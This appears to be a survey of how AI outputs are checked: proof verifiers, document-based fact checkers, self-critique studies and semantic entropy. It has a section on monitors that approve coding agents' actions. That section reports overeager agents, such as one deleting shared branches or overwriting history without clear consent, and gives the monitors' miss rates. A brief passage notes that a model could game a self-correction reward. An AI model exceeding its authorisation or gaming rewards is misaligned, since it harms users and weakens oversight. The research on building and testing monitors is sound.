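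Larger systems need a stricter verifier because their results build on one another. Danus, a successor to Rethlas, has several agents that add proved statements to a shared collection. On the matroid problem, it accepted 3,157 statements over about five days, and the main theorem depended on 499 of them. If one accepted statement in a thousand were false, independently of the others, there would be a 61% chance that all 499 were true. Danus can delete a false statement and everything that depends on it, but only after somebody notices the error. Liu reports that Danus's verifier sometimes accepts false statements, and gives this as a reason for building a better one.

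### Finding an error and confirming it

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents OSVerify, which is designed for situations where AI systems write more proofs than experts can read. Valid proofs of hard problems are rare, so mistakenly rejecting one is a serious loss. Nie and colleagues therefore first set a limit on the false alarm rate, then try to reject as many invalid proofs as they can within that limit.

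OSVerify uses separate model calls to search for errors and to confirm them, because the two jobs have conflicting requirements. A model searching a long argument has to flag anything that might be wrong, so it also reports faults that do not exist. A model confirming an error has only one specific claim to check. In a test on research-level proofs, Nie and colleagues measured how well the same model separated good cases from bad ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging specific alleged errors. The gap is large, though the scores are not strictly comparable because they come from different sets of items.

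The *proposer* first examines the whole solution. It then splits the solution in half, usually splits each half again, and searches each part separately for errors, with access to the full text. The *validator* then decides whether each objection is unfounded, minor or substantial. For example, if the proposer objects that a proof divides by x without showing that x is not zero, the validator might find that an earlier line already excludes zero (unfounded), that the missing case is trivial (minor), or that the theorem fails in that case (substantial).

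The validator judges each alleged error 16 times. A solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" verdicts that any one alleged error receives:

score = max over alleged errors e of (verdicts that call e substantial / 16)

OSVerify rejects the solution if the score reaches a chosen threshold. Taking the maximum makes sense because a single fatal error invalidates a proof. It also means that each extra objection is another chance to wrongly reject a valid proof, so the validator has to be good at dismissing false objections.

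Nie and colleagues improved the validator with further training. They labeled any fatal error alleged against a valid solution as false, since a valid solution has none. For invalid solutions, they showed an untrained validator a reference answer, had it judge each alleged error five times, and kept the errors it judged substantial at least three times.

They then compared OSVerify with voting, where the same model judges the whole solution 16 times and the system rejects it if enough verdicts are negative. They used an older model, gpt-oss-120b, to imitate a situation where the problems are too hard for the checker to solve reliably. The table shows the share of invalid solutions that each method rejected while rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. Putnam100 and Hard2Verify contain competition problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains research problems.

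| Test set | Invalid and valid solutions | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 | 58 and 50 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify | 163 and 37 | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval | 59 and 35 | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

If one research proof in a hundred were valid and each method kept 95% of the valid ones, an expert would have to read about 68 accepted proofs for every valid one with voting, 45 with OSVerify, and 40 with the trained validator. OSVerify and the trained validator would reduce the expert's reading, but most of the proofs they accepted would still be invalid.

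The percentages are probably optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold on the same solutions they used for the test. A ceiling of 5% allows only one false rejection among the 35 valid research proofs, and the same threshold could easily reject more valid proofs in a new set. Voting also had the advantage of a threshold chosen on the test solutions, so the comparison between the methods is more trustworthy than the percentages.

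OSVerify also did better than voting when both used the same amount of text. Extra votes on a whole solution eventually stop helping, because they only give a more exact estimate of how often the model would reject it. If the model usually misses an error, most of 64 votes will probably miss it too, but searching smaller parts of the solution can reveal it.

With stronger models, OSVerify has found errors in current research. It found a mistake in each of 11 papers that OpenAI had released. Experts confirmed all the mistakes, although the papers' main conclusions still held. It also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, after 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had missed it. These examples show that OSVerify can catch subtle mistakes, but not how often it misses them, because nobody knows how many other errors the papers contain.

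### Several verdicts and a reference proof

An answer is easier to check when the checker can consult a correct one. *TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to grade AI systems on 300 proofs from theoretical computer science. Its verifier receives the problem, the AI system's proof, and the original researchers' published proof. It calls Gemini 3.1 Flash, a cheap model, four times and accepts the AI system's proof only if at least three of the four verdicts are positive.

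Requiring at least three of four calls to accept a proof lets fewer wrong proofs through if the verdicts are independent. Suppose a single call accepts 20% of wrong proofs and 90% of correct ones. The three-of-four rule then accepts 4 × 0.2³ × 0.8 + 0.2⁴, or about 2.7%, of wrong proofs and about 95% of correct ones, so both kinds of error become rarer. But four calls to one model with the same instructions will often make the same mistakes, so the real improvement is probably much smaller.

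Paparas and colleagues report that the verifier was over 90% accurate on 50 correct and 50 incorrect proofs labelled by experts. They describe these proofs as held out, but also seem to have used them to tune the verifier's prompt, which would make the figure too high. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. A verifier that made ten mistakes on these proofs could have accepted a fifth of the incorrect ones, or accepted none of those and rejected a fifth of the correct ones.

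The result does not carry over to a monitor in ordinary use, because someone who asks an AI system for a new proof has no published proof to compare it with. Even in grading, a reference proof helps less when the AI system has taken a different approach, because the verifier has to follow the new argument without that help.

### Checking facts against documents

For factual questions, a monitor can often consult documents that contain the relevant facts, which is nearly as useful as having a reference answer. *SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) describes a checker for questions that require facts from several passages. The generator writes one step at a time, and the checker compares each step with the passages before the generator continues.

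One question was whether Missisa Lake and Lake Eden are in the same country. The generator first placed Lake Eden in New York because one passage describes a place called Eden there. The checker cited another passage, which places Lake Eden in Alberta, Canada, and prompted the generator to correct the step. Without the correction, the generator would probably have answered "no", although both lakes are in Canada.

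SAFE makes such checks manageable by treating each step as a single relation between two things, such as "Lake Eden, located in, Alberta". Both things and the relation must appear in the passages. The checker also rejects steps that repeat earlier ones or do not advance the reasoning, and such procedural faults made up 64% of the errors it detected. Kwon and colleagues trained the checker from a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 11,500 labelled steps. They produced many of the faulty steps by having a larger model insert errors into sound reasoning.

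SAFE raised the average accuracy of five small generators on 3,000 questions from 76.7% without a checker to 85.6%, with the largest gain on the questions that needed the longest reasoning. On a test of only 300 questions, two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 mini, each gained about three points, or nine or ten more correct answers. On the hardest of the three question sets, GPT-5.4 mini did slightly worse with the checker.

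Part of SAFE's benefit may come from the checker helping to solve the question. The checker's comments diagnose the error and give guidance on what to do next. Llama 3.1 8B was right 66.6% of the time without a checker, 77.9% when it received only the diagnosis, and 85.4% when it received only the guidance. With the checker, all five generators scored between 84% and 86%, however well they had done alone. Kwon and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works with any generator. It could equally mean that the checker does much of the reasoning, in which case a better checker would matter more than a better generator.

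Kwon and colleagues measured how SAFE affects final answers, but not how many sound steps it rejects. They give examples of false alarms from a related filter, which they used to remove questions that the passages could not answer. The filter flagged between 3% and 14% of the questions, depending on the set, and some of these were answerable. For example, it flagged a question about which of two film directors was older, even though the passages gave both birth dates.

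This filtering also made the main test easier than ordinary use, because the passages nearly always contained the answer. In a separate experiment, Kwon and colleagues removed one necessary passage and trained the checker to write a search query when something was missing. Accuracy was 44.9% with the incomplete passages and 85.8% after the search. Recognising missing evidence thus improved accuracy far more than the checker's other corrections did, at least when a search could find what was missing.

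### Approving an agent's actions

When a language model works as an agent, the monitor has to judge what the model is about to do as well as what it writes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked the user before it ran a command or changed a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users approved 93% of these requests, and many stopped reading them carefully. In *auto mode*, a language model decides whether to approve them instead of the user.

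Most of the actions the monitor has to stop come from an agent that is trying too hard to help. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old versions of some code. The agent prepared to delete branches from the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The monitor therefore has to judge both whether an action is dangerous and whether the user agreed to it.

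Auto mode allows harmless actions, such as reading files or editing files within the project, without a check. The monitor, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when Anthropic described it, judges the rest in two stages. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it blocks an action, the second stage reasons about the same information at greater length and can reverse the decision. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might make a bad action sound reasonable. Anthropic found that the monitor caught fewer overeager actions when it also received the explanations and the results of earlier commands. A version that received only the commands missed fewer overeager actions, but it blocked actions the user had plainly requested.

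Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data elsewhere.

| Monitor | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data transfers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but roughly triples the misses, the same trade-off that comes with a confirmation step in checking proofs. Anthropic accepted it for practical reasons. In a session with 200 harmless actions, the first stage alone would block about 17 of them, while both stages together would block fewer than one. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the user has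 to step in.

A miss rate of 17% on 52 actions means about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had approved the action. For example, it took a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. More careful instructions either failed to solve this or caused other problems.

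Whether such a monitor is good enough depends on what it replaces. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the agent's auto mode with people. A research firm had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers also became less careful, refusing about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

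The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which made them easier for a monitor to judge than an overeager action the user might have wanted. Even so, the difference is too large to dismiss, and it suggests a person who clicks through hundreds of requests is a poor monitor. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

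OpenAI has a similar monitor for its own programming agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Codex works freely inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area of the computer, and needs approval only to act outside it. In the paper's illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions needed approval. The monitor approved 713 and refused 7, and the agent found safer alternatives to 4 of those 7. The monitor refused 90.3% of a set of artificial overeager actions.

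Trębacz and colleagues also report that the monitor approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. Some of the requests it refused may have been dangerous, as may some it approved, so its false alarm rate was not necessarily 0.9%. Somebody would have to label the requests independently to calculate how often it refused safe requests or approved dangerous ones.

An outside test of auto mode gave much worse results than Anthropic's. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 115 of 142 actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. The testers wrote their own scenarios, varying how risky the setting was and how much an action could affect, and another Claude model first judged which actions went too far. Different scenarios or a stricter idea of consent could explain much of the gap, so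 a company that wants to rely on such a monitor needs to test it on its own agents' work.

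## Language models that check their own answers

The easiest monitor to set up is the generator itself. A developer asks the model to review and improve what it has just written, without paying for a second model or writing tests. The same short instructions can be used for almost any task. When the model has no outside information about whether its answer is right, researchers call this self-critique or *intrinsic self-correction*, and they have disagreed since 2023 about whether it works.

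### Answer, critique, revise

The standard protocol uses three prompts: one to get an answer, one to have the model find problems with that answer, and one that repeats the question with the critique attached. Shorter versions combine the critique and the new answer in one prompt, and longer ones repeat the cycle until the model approves its own answer. The revised answer usually replaces the original automatically, so a bad critique can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

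Self-checking seemed likely to help because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. A model that writes token by token also cannot take back an early mistake, but it can read the whole draft on a second pass. Self-Refine, a 2023 method from Madaan and colleagues, had one model write, criticise and rewrite its own output over several rounds. *Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Self-Refine improved results by 20% on average across its tasks, but only modestly in mathematics. Reflexion, a 2023 method from Shinn and colleagues, had a model write notes on its failed attempts and read them before trying again. The Reflexion paper called self-reflection "extremely useful to learn complex tasks over a handful of trials". *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023) soon tested this claim on graph colouring.

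### Early negative results

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked why a model doesn't give the right answer in the first place if it can recognise it. They ran the three-prompt protocol for two rounds on school mathematics problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA) and questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA). They also repeated the procedure of some earlier studies, in which a program compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the revision as soon as the answer was right.

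| Model and test | First answer | After two self-critiques | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

Self-critique lowered accuracy in every row. The GPT-4 figures come from only 100 or 200 questions each, but GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 also lost accuracy, and rewording the critique prompt did not help. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer on GSM8K, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options tend to look relevant, and asking the model to review its answer may have pushed it towards one of them.

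The answer key prevents this damage because the model revises only its wrong answers. The key can also make random guessing look like correction. CommonSenseQA offers five options, so after a wrong first answer, two random guesses among the other four would find the right one half the time. With the answer key, GPT-3.5 corrected 57% of its wrong answers, barely better than guessing.

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) examined how GPT-4 judged its own solutions. GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each type, including the 24 puzzle (combining four numbers by arithmetic to make 24) and Blocksworld (rearranging stacks of blocks). It proposed a solution, judged it and tried again until it approved one or had used 15 rounds. For comparison, an exact checker judged the solutions instead. In one setup the checker named the first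 error, and in another it only rejected wrong answers and GPT-4 started afresh each time.

| Task | Single answer | Self-critique | Exact checker, first error named | Exact checker, 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 puzzle | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

On graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted 5 of the 118 correct solutions it judged (4.2%) and 6.5% of the wrong ones, so a solution it accepted was slightly less likely to be correct than one it rejected. If it accepted none, the system submitted its last attempt, so GPT-4 could find a correct colouring, reject it and finish with a wrong one.

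GPT-4's comments on answers were no better than its verdicts. In graph colouring, it mentioned edges that did not exist. In the 24 puzzle, it sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong. Self-critique did help in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 rejected only 15% of correct plans, but an exact checker helped far more. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) had already found self-critique inferior to an exact checker in planning, and attributed this to the model's poor verdicts.

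### Finding a mistake and repairing it

A failed self-critique could mean that the model cannot find its mistakes, or that it finds them but cannot fix them. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) separates these possibilities using 2,186 step-by-step solutions written by Google's PaLM 2, each marked with the location of its first mistake, if any. In one, PaLM 2 was sorting four words alphabetically and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. GPT-4, the best of five models tested, gave the right location, or correctly reported no mistake, for only 52.9% of the solutions.

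Once the researchers told the model where the error was, it corrected many of the wrong answers and spoiled few of the right ones. The frontal-lobe patients in the card-sorting test have the opposite problem, since they know they are wrong but do not change their behaviour. This result also explains why exact error messages are so valuable to a model that cannot produce them itself.

PaLM 2 had written all the solutions, so the experiment with GPT-4 measured how well it finds another model's mistakes, not its own. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that later models still struggled to find the first wrong step in a student's solution, even when given a correct reference solution. A student's solution can differ from the reference without being wrong, because the student may have used another method.

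### Why earlier gains looked larger

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed research published up to May 2024 and found no major study that showed a model correcting itself on general tasks, under fair conditions, using only the feedback it was prompted to give on its own answers. Some reported gains depended on answer keys. In one Reflexion experiment, for instance, the feedback came from comparing the model's answer with the correct one.

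In other cases, the critique seemed useful because it gave the model task requirements that the first prompt had left out. One of the Self-Refine tasks was to write text containing a given set of words. When Huang and colleagues reran it with the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they moved the fuller instructions from the critique stage into the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

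Kamoi and colleagues apply the same standard to outside help. If a system can search the web only when correcting an answer, part of its gain from correction may disappear once it can also search before answering. They also identify tasks where self-critique should work. For example, a list of politicians born in New York can be checked one name at a time, and checking a name is easier than compiling the list.

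### When revision pays

Two numbers determine whether revision raises accuracy. If p is the share of first answers that are right, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − p)f − pb

Self-checking raises accuracy only if f/b is greater than p/(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that are right at first, f is the share of wrong answers the model corrects, and b is the share of right answers it changes to wrong ones. A model that is more often right at first has fewer wrong answers to correct and more right answers to spoil, so it needs a much higher ratio of f to b than an inaccurate model does.

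*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B became less accurate when it revised its answers to yes-or-no questions about short passages. It corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made only 5.4% of its right answers wrong. But 89% of its first answers were right, so it corrected 122 answers and made 159 wrong. At these rates, revision would have improved accuracy only if fewer than about 87% of the first answers had been right.

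Zhang studied 29 open-weight models on three tests, in 82 model-test combinations. Always accepting the model's revised answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 combinations on passage questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics, and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. On the passage questions, all five prompts that Zhang compared lowered average accuracy across 11 models. A neutral request to double-check lowered it least. Prompts that pressed the model to switch changed additional answers, and more of these went from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

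One response is to revise only some answers. Zhang trained small programs, called gates, to predict from the first answer whether revising it would be worthwhile. For Qwen2.5-7B on the passage questions, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while using the gate raised it to 86.0%. But on causal reasoning, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while using the gate left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats the gate results as exploratory because the surviving records do not show in every case that the gates were tested on questions that had not been used to tune them.

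### Tasks that suit self-critique

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks where self-correction fixes more answers than it breaks. They tested five models on six benchmarks: satisfiability problems, where the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula; BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks; expert-level multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam; and the word games Wordle, Hangman and Codenames. They used the full three-prompt protocol for BBEH and Humanity's Last Exam, and combined critique and revision in one prompt for the other tasks. The table shows some of the results. "Fixed" and "broken" are shares of all questions, so the change in accuracy is "fixed" minus "broken", apart from rounding.

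| Model and test | Right at first | Fixed | Broken | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, satisfiability | 75.6% | 17.9% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | 35.0% | 12.75% | 13.25% | 34.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Humanity's Last Exam | 11.0% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, BBEH open answers | 35.3% | 14.1% | 2.4% | 47.0% |
| Gemini Pro, BBEH multiple choice | 84.0% | 4.0% | 2.9% | 85.1% |
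| Gemini Pro, Humanity's Last Exam | 34.2% | 10.6% | 9.3% | 35.4% |

On its first two tests, satisfiability problems and BBEH multiple-choice questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected many of its wrong answers, but it replaced right answers with wrong ones only on BBEH. There, it corrected about a fifth of its wrong answers and replaced more than a third of its right answers with wrong ones. A model can check a proposed solution to a satisfiability problem against the formula clause by clause, so it has no reason to reject a correct one.

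Haiku's score on Humanity's Last Exam rose slightly after revision, but it kept fewer than a quarter of its right answers, so most of the final score came from questions it had first got wrong. It seems mostly to have answered the questions again rather than checked its answers. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), which compares revisions by models with revisions by people, describes the same pattern on tasks with objective answers. Asking again gives the model no new information that conflicts with its first answer, and its revision is much like a fresh attempt.

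In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. Haiku, an extreme case, replaced its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Most of the other models improved slightly.

To test whether ease of checking explains the gains, Stav and colleagues had two language models rate the 23 kinds of BBEH task for how easily someone could verify an answer. These ratings had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain from revision, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. But zebra puzzles, a type of logic puzzle, had the largest gain, 16.2 points, despite a below-average rating for verifiability, while scores on recommending films fell by 4.3 points. How much reasoning a task needed also predicted the gain, with a correlation of 0.54. For Gemini 3 Pro alone, the correlation with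 verifiability was only 0.13.

Gemini Pro, the strongest model in the study, improved on every benchmark, but usually by only one or two points. Stav and colleagues suggest that it had little room to improve or had already corrected itself while reasoning. The first explanation can account for its rise from 97% to 100% on satisfiability, but not for its result on Humanity's Last Exam, where nearly two thirds of its first answers were wrong. On that exam, it corrected 16% of its wrong answers and changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones.

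The study does not show how much of the gain comes from self-critique itself. The critique prompt for satisfiability told the model to check every clause one by one, but the first prompt did not. Stav and colleagues made sure that the critique prompts added no new facts or constraints, but a checking procedure is also help, and it might have worked just as well in the first prompt. They also did not compare revision with using the same computation to generate several answers and take a vote. Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison for copies of GPT-3.5 that debated one another. On school mathematics, debate with nine responses scored 83.0%, while a simple vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

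### A planner that checks every move

Planning provides stronger evidence that self-critique can work. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) used self-critique, with no outside checker, to raise Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate on Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks from 49.8% to 89.3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 68% to 89.5%. Both models date from 2024, and GPT-4 had gained much less from self-critique on the same kind of puzzle.

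The critique prompt includes the rules of the puzzle and tells the model how to apply them. For each action in the plan, the model checks the preconditions and writes out the new state. Before it approves picking up a block, for example, it has to confirm that the hand is empty and that nothing is on top of the block. It then records that the hand holds the block. If it finds an error, the failed plan and the critique go into the prompt for the next attempt.

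This turns one difficult judgment about a whole plan into a series of simple ones, similar to how the Modular Agentic Planner's Monitor checks one move at a time. Bohnet and colleagues found that consistent checking required both the preconditions and the written-out states. When the model critiqued each plan five times and took the majority verdict, it did almost as well as when an exact plan validator supplied the verdicts.

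With this method, Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 18.9% to only 32.8% on delivery problems with up to four cities and eight packages. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller model, did not improve on Blocksworld at all. As with the Modular Agentic Planner, the method's practical value is in tasks whose rules nobody has turned into code.

### Gains and losses that come from formatting

Some apparent corrections don't change the model's reasoning. Researchers usually use a program to extract the model's final answer, and the program marks the answer wrong if the model runs out of space or writes it in an unexpected form. A second attempt can then be marked correct just because it gives the same answer in full and in the expected form.

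*The Calibration Floor* (2026) ran the same models on the same tasks with two sets of prompts. With prompts that often led to cut-off responses, many revised answers were unreadable, and revision seemed to do harm. With repaired prompts, most of the remaining formatting failures were in the first answers, and revision seemed to help. The paper proposes splitting the total change into one part due to content and two due to format, one for each attempt.

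This is a reason to doubt the largest gain among Zhang's school mathematics examples. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, but the model normally solves most of these problems, so many of its first answers may have been cut off or badly formatted. Zhang warns that answer extraction and length limits can alter the results. The same problem can exaggerate losses. Wan and colleagues report that revision with a checklist lowered o3-mini's score on the 24 puzzle from 86.7% to zero. A model that solves most of the puzzles is unlikely to replace every correct solution with a wrong one, so a formatting failure seems the better explanation.

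### Training models to correct themselves

The experiments described so far used ordinary models with special prompts. Developers can also train a model to correct its own answers, but showing it examples of corrected mistakes is not enough. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tested this with programming. A model trained on pairs of wrong and right programs became good at repairing wrong programs that the researchers gave it, but it did worse at revising its own programs than before the training. The mistakes in the examples differed from those it now made, and some of its own programs needed no repair.

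SCoRe, the method introduced in that paper, trains a model on its own attempts. The model answers each problem twice and is rewarded for correct answers. It could learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it, which would earn a good reward without any correction. To prevent this, SCoRe first trains the second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written. It then trains both attempts, with an extra reward for improving from the first to the second.

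On competition mathematics, the trained model's second answers were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first. It fixed 14.5% of its wrong answers, compared with 9.5% before training, while changes from right to wrong fell from 15.8% to 1.4%. Most of the benefit came from learning not to change right answers. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems the model had not trained on, its second attempts scored 12.2 points higher than its first.

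S²R, a 2025 method from Ma and colleagues, trains a model to verify and revise its answers. It rewards both the final answer and the intermediate steps. A reward for the final answer alone gives the model little information about which of its checks were sound.

### Checking within the working-out

Reasoning models take this further by checking while they work. Their developers also reward correct final answers, which can strengthen any behavior that makes those answers more likely. For example, a model multiplying 17 by 24 might get 398, then try 17 × 25 − 17 and get 408. Because the results differ, it can redo the first calculation before answering, without being told to. If the results agree, it can continue.

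Models without this training are much weaker at it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) studied ordinary instruction-following models. When the experimenters inserted words of doubt into a model's reasoning, the model changed course, but it did not reliably detect on its own when doubt was warranted.

If a reasoning model has already checked its work, a separate request to criticise the answer may only give it more chances to introduce errors. Wan and colleagues tested this on five sets of problems: the 24 puzzle, word sorting, chess positions with a checkmate in one move, and two mathematics competition exams. The table gives average accuracy after one revision.

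| Model | First answer | Self-Refine | Reflexion | Restating the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34% | 36% | 34% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 70% | 72% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 61% | 55% | 72% |

Self-Refine and Reflexion lowered the average scores of both reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. On the 24 puzzle, Self-Refine fixed 5.1% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and broke 37.8%. In Wan and colleagues' own method, shown in the last column, the model writes down the variables, the constraints and the general type of problem, then uses that description to produce a new solution without criticising its earlier answer. All three models improved, so a second pass can still help a reasoning model if it directs attention to the problem's requirements. The mathematics tests are short, however, so a single problem can shift their scores by several points.

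These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Gemini Pro's small gains in the study by Stav and colleagues suggest that a second pass harms newer models less but also helps them less. It is harder to measure how well a current model checks itself while working out an answer, because there is no separate first answer to compare with the final one.

### What outside information adds

Language models can now sometimes correct their own answers, although the claim that they cannot was fairly accurate for the models and prompts of 2023. Claude Haiku 4.5 fixed most of the satisfiability problems it had failed without making any correct answer wrong, Gemini 1.5 Pro came close to an exact validator in Blocksworld, and training taught a model to stop changing its right answers to wrong ones. But in direct comparisons, outside information has nearly always worked better than self-critique.

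*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects five comparisons between a model's feedback on its own answers and feedback from an outside source. The outside feedback led to better results in all five. Two of the comparisons deserve less weight because they use Huang and colleagues' answer keys, which no real system would have. The two from Stechly and colleagues use exact checkers that a developer could run. In the fifth, GPT-4 repaired 33.3% of faulty programs with its own comments and 52.6% with comments from people. All five involve GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so they show that outside feedback had an advantage but don't measure how large it is today.

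Self-checking fails most clearly when the model lacks the knowledge it needs. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls self-critique circular because the critic has the same blind spots as the generator, and notes that internal feedback cannot identify a fact the model doesn't know. Missing knowledge is not a problem in satisfiability and Blocksworld tasks, because the prompt contains everything needed to check an answer.

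A model can also judge its own arguments too leniently. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) changed only which model did the checking and kept the candidate answers, the prompt and the decision rule the same. The model that had produced the derivations judged them sound roughly ten times as often as an independent checker did, which made self-checking a net loss. GPT-4 had made the opposite mistake with its graph colourings, rejecting nearly all the correct ones, so self-checking can err in either direction. As the title indicates, the benefit depended on a stronger checker, so part of the difference may reflect the checker's ability more than its independence.

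Self-correction and outside checks can also work together. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026), checks run while the generator is still reasoning. They take little compute and need no second language model. When a check fails, the generator receives the result and tries to correct its reasoning. Accuracy improved on the flagged answers, although the models had not been trained to use such feedback. The checks can examine only claims that the generator states explicitly, so the paper suggests training future models to write out intermediate claims in a form that a simple program can test.

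## Confidence and internal signals as monitors

A monitor can also look for signs of uncertainty in the generator instead of checking the content of its answer. These signs include different answers to the same question and patterns of internal activity that tend to accompany mistakes. Such monitors need no answer key or list of rules while running, so they can cover factual questions for which no exact checker exists. But because they measure the generator's state rather than the answer's correctness, they can miss errors that the generator makes consistently.

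### Semantic entropy

The probabilities a language model gives to its tokens are an imperfect measure of its confidence in an answer, because they also reflect uncertainty about wording. A model asked for the capital of France may divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", although all three give the same answer. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) proposed a measure of uncertainty that counts only differences in meaning.

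The method has the model answer the same question ten times, with some randomness in the choice of words. A language model, or a smaller program built for the purpose, then compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the *semantic entropy* is:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of 5, 3 and 2 by meaning. The entropy is −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2), or about 1.03. It would be 0 if all ten answers meant the same thing, and about 2.30, the maximum, if they all had different meanings. Counting answers works even when a company does not reveal its model's probabilities. The standard version uses those probabilities to weight the groups and performs about as well.

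In one of the paper's examples, Llama 2 had to describe the function of a protein called stard10. Different answers involved the cell's internal skeleton, the shuffling of genes and the metabolism of fats, so the entropy was high and correctly signalled a confabulation. The grouping step can go wrong. For a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers were "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

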